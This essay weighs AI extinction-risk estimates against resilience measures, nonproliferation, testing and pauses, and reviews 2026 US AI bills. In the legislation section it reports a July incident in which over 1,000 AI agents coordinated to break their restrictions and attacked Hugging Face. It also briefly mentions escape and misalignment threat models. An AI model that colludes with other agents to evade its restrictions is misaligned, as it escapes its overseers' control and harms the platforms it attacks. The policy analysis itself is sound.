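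They also want governments to pay for better evidence. Researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. They also suggest joint research by people who disagree, like the 2023 follow-up to the XPT.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave more concrete examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Against cyberattacks, they would have friendly testers use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and would pay outsiders who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. All of these measures would also work against attackers who don't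 use AI.

Resilience may also bring an economic return. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND report from July 2026, Jackson argues that countries able to cope with recurring AI accidents could overtake those that won the initial race to develop the technology. Jackson bases this conclusion on a comparison of invented scenarios, so it supports the case for resilience but does not measure the benefits.

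Resilience policies would help at every level of risk, but only if someone carries them out. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of these. A restriction on a few companies is easier to impose and more satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

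### Why they think restrictions could raise the risk

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their 2025 essay makes this argument mainly about nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. These policies include licences to build models, bans on open models and export controls on chips.

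They expect some developers to get around such limits. The techniques for building AI are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and in 2026 they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable bottleneck for AI.

A limit that doesn't fully hold might be useless without being harmful, so they need a further argument to show that it would do harm. They say that if thousands of products depend on a handful of permitted models, one flaw exposes them all, as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the permitted companies' researchers could study the most capable systems closely. If a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) were stolen, a society that had relied on keeping them secret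 would have few other defences.

They add that the same habit of central control encourages companies to let AI systems make safety decisions and to give them more personal data and authority to do so. That would give AI systems some of the power people fear they might take.

These are plausible ways for a restriction to backfire, but most of them lead to cyberattacks and abuses of power, and the step from there to extinction is as speculative as the arguments Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The argument also fits a ban on open models, which leaves the leading companies with a more exclusive product, much better than it fits a pause that applies to those companies too. Such a pause would still preserve any lead they already had, and it would be at least as hard to enforce as the ban.

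Someone can oppose nonproliferation and still think the danger is high. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions of people, that some people will try, and that nobody can reliably stop them today. She still rejects the conclusion that governments must keep the models out of most people's hands.

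Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction either. They consider whether a restriction anticipates harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these it does, the stronger the justification they want. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare, and chip export controls as modest.

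### The AI 2027 group's reply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objects most strongly to their classifying catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, as a "speculative" risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero once researchers learn more. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative, because no observation available today could settle whether one will happen in the next decade.

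The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty about both AI and nuclear war. For example, the risk of nuclear war could depend decisively on whether China's leader already plans to invade Taiwan, which forecasters don't know. They also disagree about the risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case but calls this a difference of degree. The difference is large, since the middle half of the XPT's AI experts differed 48-fold about extinction, but the project is right that no clear line separates the two cases.

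Its second objection is that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and such calculations rest on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on the best available guess. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that a government with too little information should "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

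The pandemic comparison would be a good answer to somebody who proposed doing nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor propose a long list of precautions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is inferring their advice on speculative risks, since they gave no explicit recommendation. The comparison is also a better argument for measuring trends than for trusting p(doom), because in March 2020 the people who were worried had growing case counts and records of earlier pandemics.

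The reply is stronger on whether resilience would be enough. It argues that spam filters and security training work against ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service facing a hostile foreign agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. If AI systems became as capable as a foreign intelligence agency and had goals of their own, better defences at hospitals wouldn't remove the need to control those goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive within any period they can usefully plan for, so the disagreement again depends on a forecast.

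The two sides also disagree about when to start. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could sensibly prepare for factories but could not have predicted computers. The AI Futures Project guesses that they think the next stage is 50 to 100 years away, and replies that some early steps would still be worthwhile, just as people now wish earlier generations had used fewer antibiotics and built more houses. But early action on antibiotics would have been useful because doctors knew what to do. For a danger nobody understands well, the early steps most likely to help are research and monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend.

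### Three policies at three risk levels

A small calculation shows what it takes for a policy to work at every risk level. **All the payoffs below are illustrative.** They value the lives of everyone alive today at $2.2 million each, AIRO's rate, which makes extinction a loss of about $18,000 trillion. Each policy's net value is then

ordinary benefits − cost + share of the risk removed × probability of extinction × $18,000 trillion.

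The ordinary benefits are those a policy would bring if extinction were impossible, such as fewer cyberattacks.

| Policy | Ordinary benefits minus cost | Share of extinction risk removed | Net value if the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience measures | +$0.05 trillion | 1% | **+$0.07 trillion** | +$1.85 trillion | +$18.1 trillion |
| Mandatory testing | −$0.06 trillion | 2% | −$0.02 trillion | **+$3.5 trillion** | +$35.9 trillion |
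| Pause | −$10 trillion | 5% | −$9.9 trillion | −$1.0 trillion | **+$80 trillion** |

Only the resilience measures are worth having at all three probability levels. They pass because of the table's assumption that their ordinary benefits exceed their cost, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. If those benefits were instead $50 billion less than the cost, the measures would not be worth having at 0.01%.

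Testing becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.017% and better than resilience at 0.06%. The pause becomes worthwhile above 1.1% and better than testing at 1.8%. A government can adopt more than one policy, so the risk at which each becomes worthwhile usually matters more than the ranking. With these payoffs, someone who accepted the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and someone who accepted the AI experts' 3% would both want resilience and testing, and would disagree only about the pause.

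This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's approach up to a point, because people can agree on many policies without agreeing on p(doom). But a policy that is worthwhile at every probability can be far from the best at any particular one, and the loss is greatest if the pessimists are right. If the risk is 10%, a government that adopts only the resilience measures gives up $62 trillion compared with the pause.

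The figures for the pause are also the least certain. If it cost $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, it would pay for itself at any risk above 0.11%. The larger uncertainty is whether it would reduce the risk at all. If it has a 60% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 5%, it removes only 1% on average. It then breaks even at a risk of 5.6% and is worth $10 trillion less than resilience at every level of risk. If it were certain to add 5%, the net loss would grow with the risk, reaching $100 trillion at a risk of 10%. A government considering a pause therefore needs to know what the pause would do at least as much as it needs a better p(doom).

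### Harford's case for scenarios

Harford doubts that exchanging percentages is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He takes an example from *Scenarios*, a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden, who once met the strategic planners of a large mainframe computer company. The planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Much of that computing power went into laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes, so even a perfectly accurate forecast might have left the company unprepared. Harford suggests, jokingly, that a science-fiction writer would have been more useful to the planners than their graphs.

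The table above has the same weakness, since its three worlds differ only in a number. A 10% risk could come mostly from terrorists with a stolen model, and then screening purchases of biological materials would help a great deal. It could come from systems that escape while a company is still developing them, and then a test just before release would be too late. Or it could come from people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back, and then neither measure would do much. A government can learn which defences it lacks by working through these cases, but not from a p(doom) estimate.

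Scenarios can introduce their own bias, though, by making an outcome seem more likely. Naming a mechanism seems to have raised the estimates in the AI Impacts survey, and a more vivid story could raise them further. Policymakers also still need at least a rough sense of which scenarios are more likely in order to divide a budget between them.

### What the proposals of 2026 rest on

If p(doom) drives policy, it should appear in the reasons legislators give, and it does in one bill. A March draft of U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity, with no time span. This is one of ten items about prominent people in a list of warnings, most of which concern jobs. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, job losses,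 electricity bills and much else, and nothing in it would need to change if Hinton's figure were 1%.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set rules. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives no probability. It relies on a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to break their restrictions. The company took nearly two weeks to discover this. The announcement also quotes promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay their work if it became unsafe. Sanders referred to the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

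Sanders and Casar announced the most drastic proposal of the autumn on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned and Hubinger posted his 10%, so it can't have been a reaction to that number.

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a longer draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. In a statement from Obernolte's office, the co-sponsor Scott Peters said he wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us". Another supporter, Andrew Freedman, argued in remarks published by Capitol Releases that the government should rely on competing independent verifiers because AI is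 hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Both arguments are about the speed of the technology, and neither depends on an estimate of p(doom).

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, but that their statements and actions shifted noticeably in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The officials seem to have responded to a demonstrated capability after years of extinction estimates had failed to move them.

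Expert alarm still matters without a percentage. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The bill would have a federal centre measure over time how well AI systems carry out AI research.

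*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows what would trigger the main restriction in each proposal.

| Proposal | Main restriction | What triggers it |
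|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | no new AI data centres | the lack of the laws it demands |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | independent audits | being a large frontier developer |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | no superintelligence | an AI system's capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | government approval | the planned release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | limits on how fast capabilities grow | a decision by the regulator |
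| Altman and Brockman's limits | proof of adequate safeguards | a measured level of capability |

None of these triggers is a probability of extinction. P(doom) may still have influenced these policies, because a legislator can be moved by a number and then give other reasons in public. A ban with prison terms of up to 20 years would also be hard to defend if the risk were one in ten million. But the evidence fits a modest role for p(doom), as one of several signs that experts are worried, much better than the idea that governments calculate policy from it.

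Basing a policy on an AI capability instead of a probability doesn't remove the vagueness. Sanders and Casar's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, but their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models might already meet the second definition. Prosecutors would have to settle whether a system qualified, the kind of dispute that Metaculus's forecasters avoided by using exam results to measure human-machine parity.

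Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits based on something easier to measure: perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

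Researchers can at least test Kaplan's objections, which they can't do with a p(doom). But they could not determine the right limit from the measurements alone. Someone would have to judge how dangerous each level of capability is and how much danger is acceptable, and people who put the risk of extinction at 10% would probably choose a different limit from people who put it at 0.01%.
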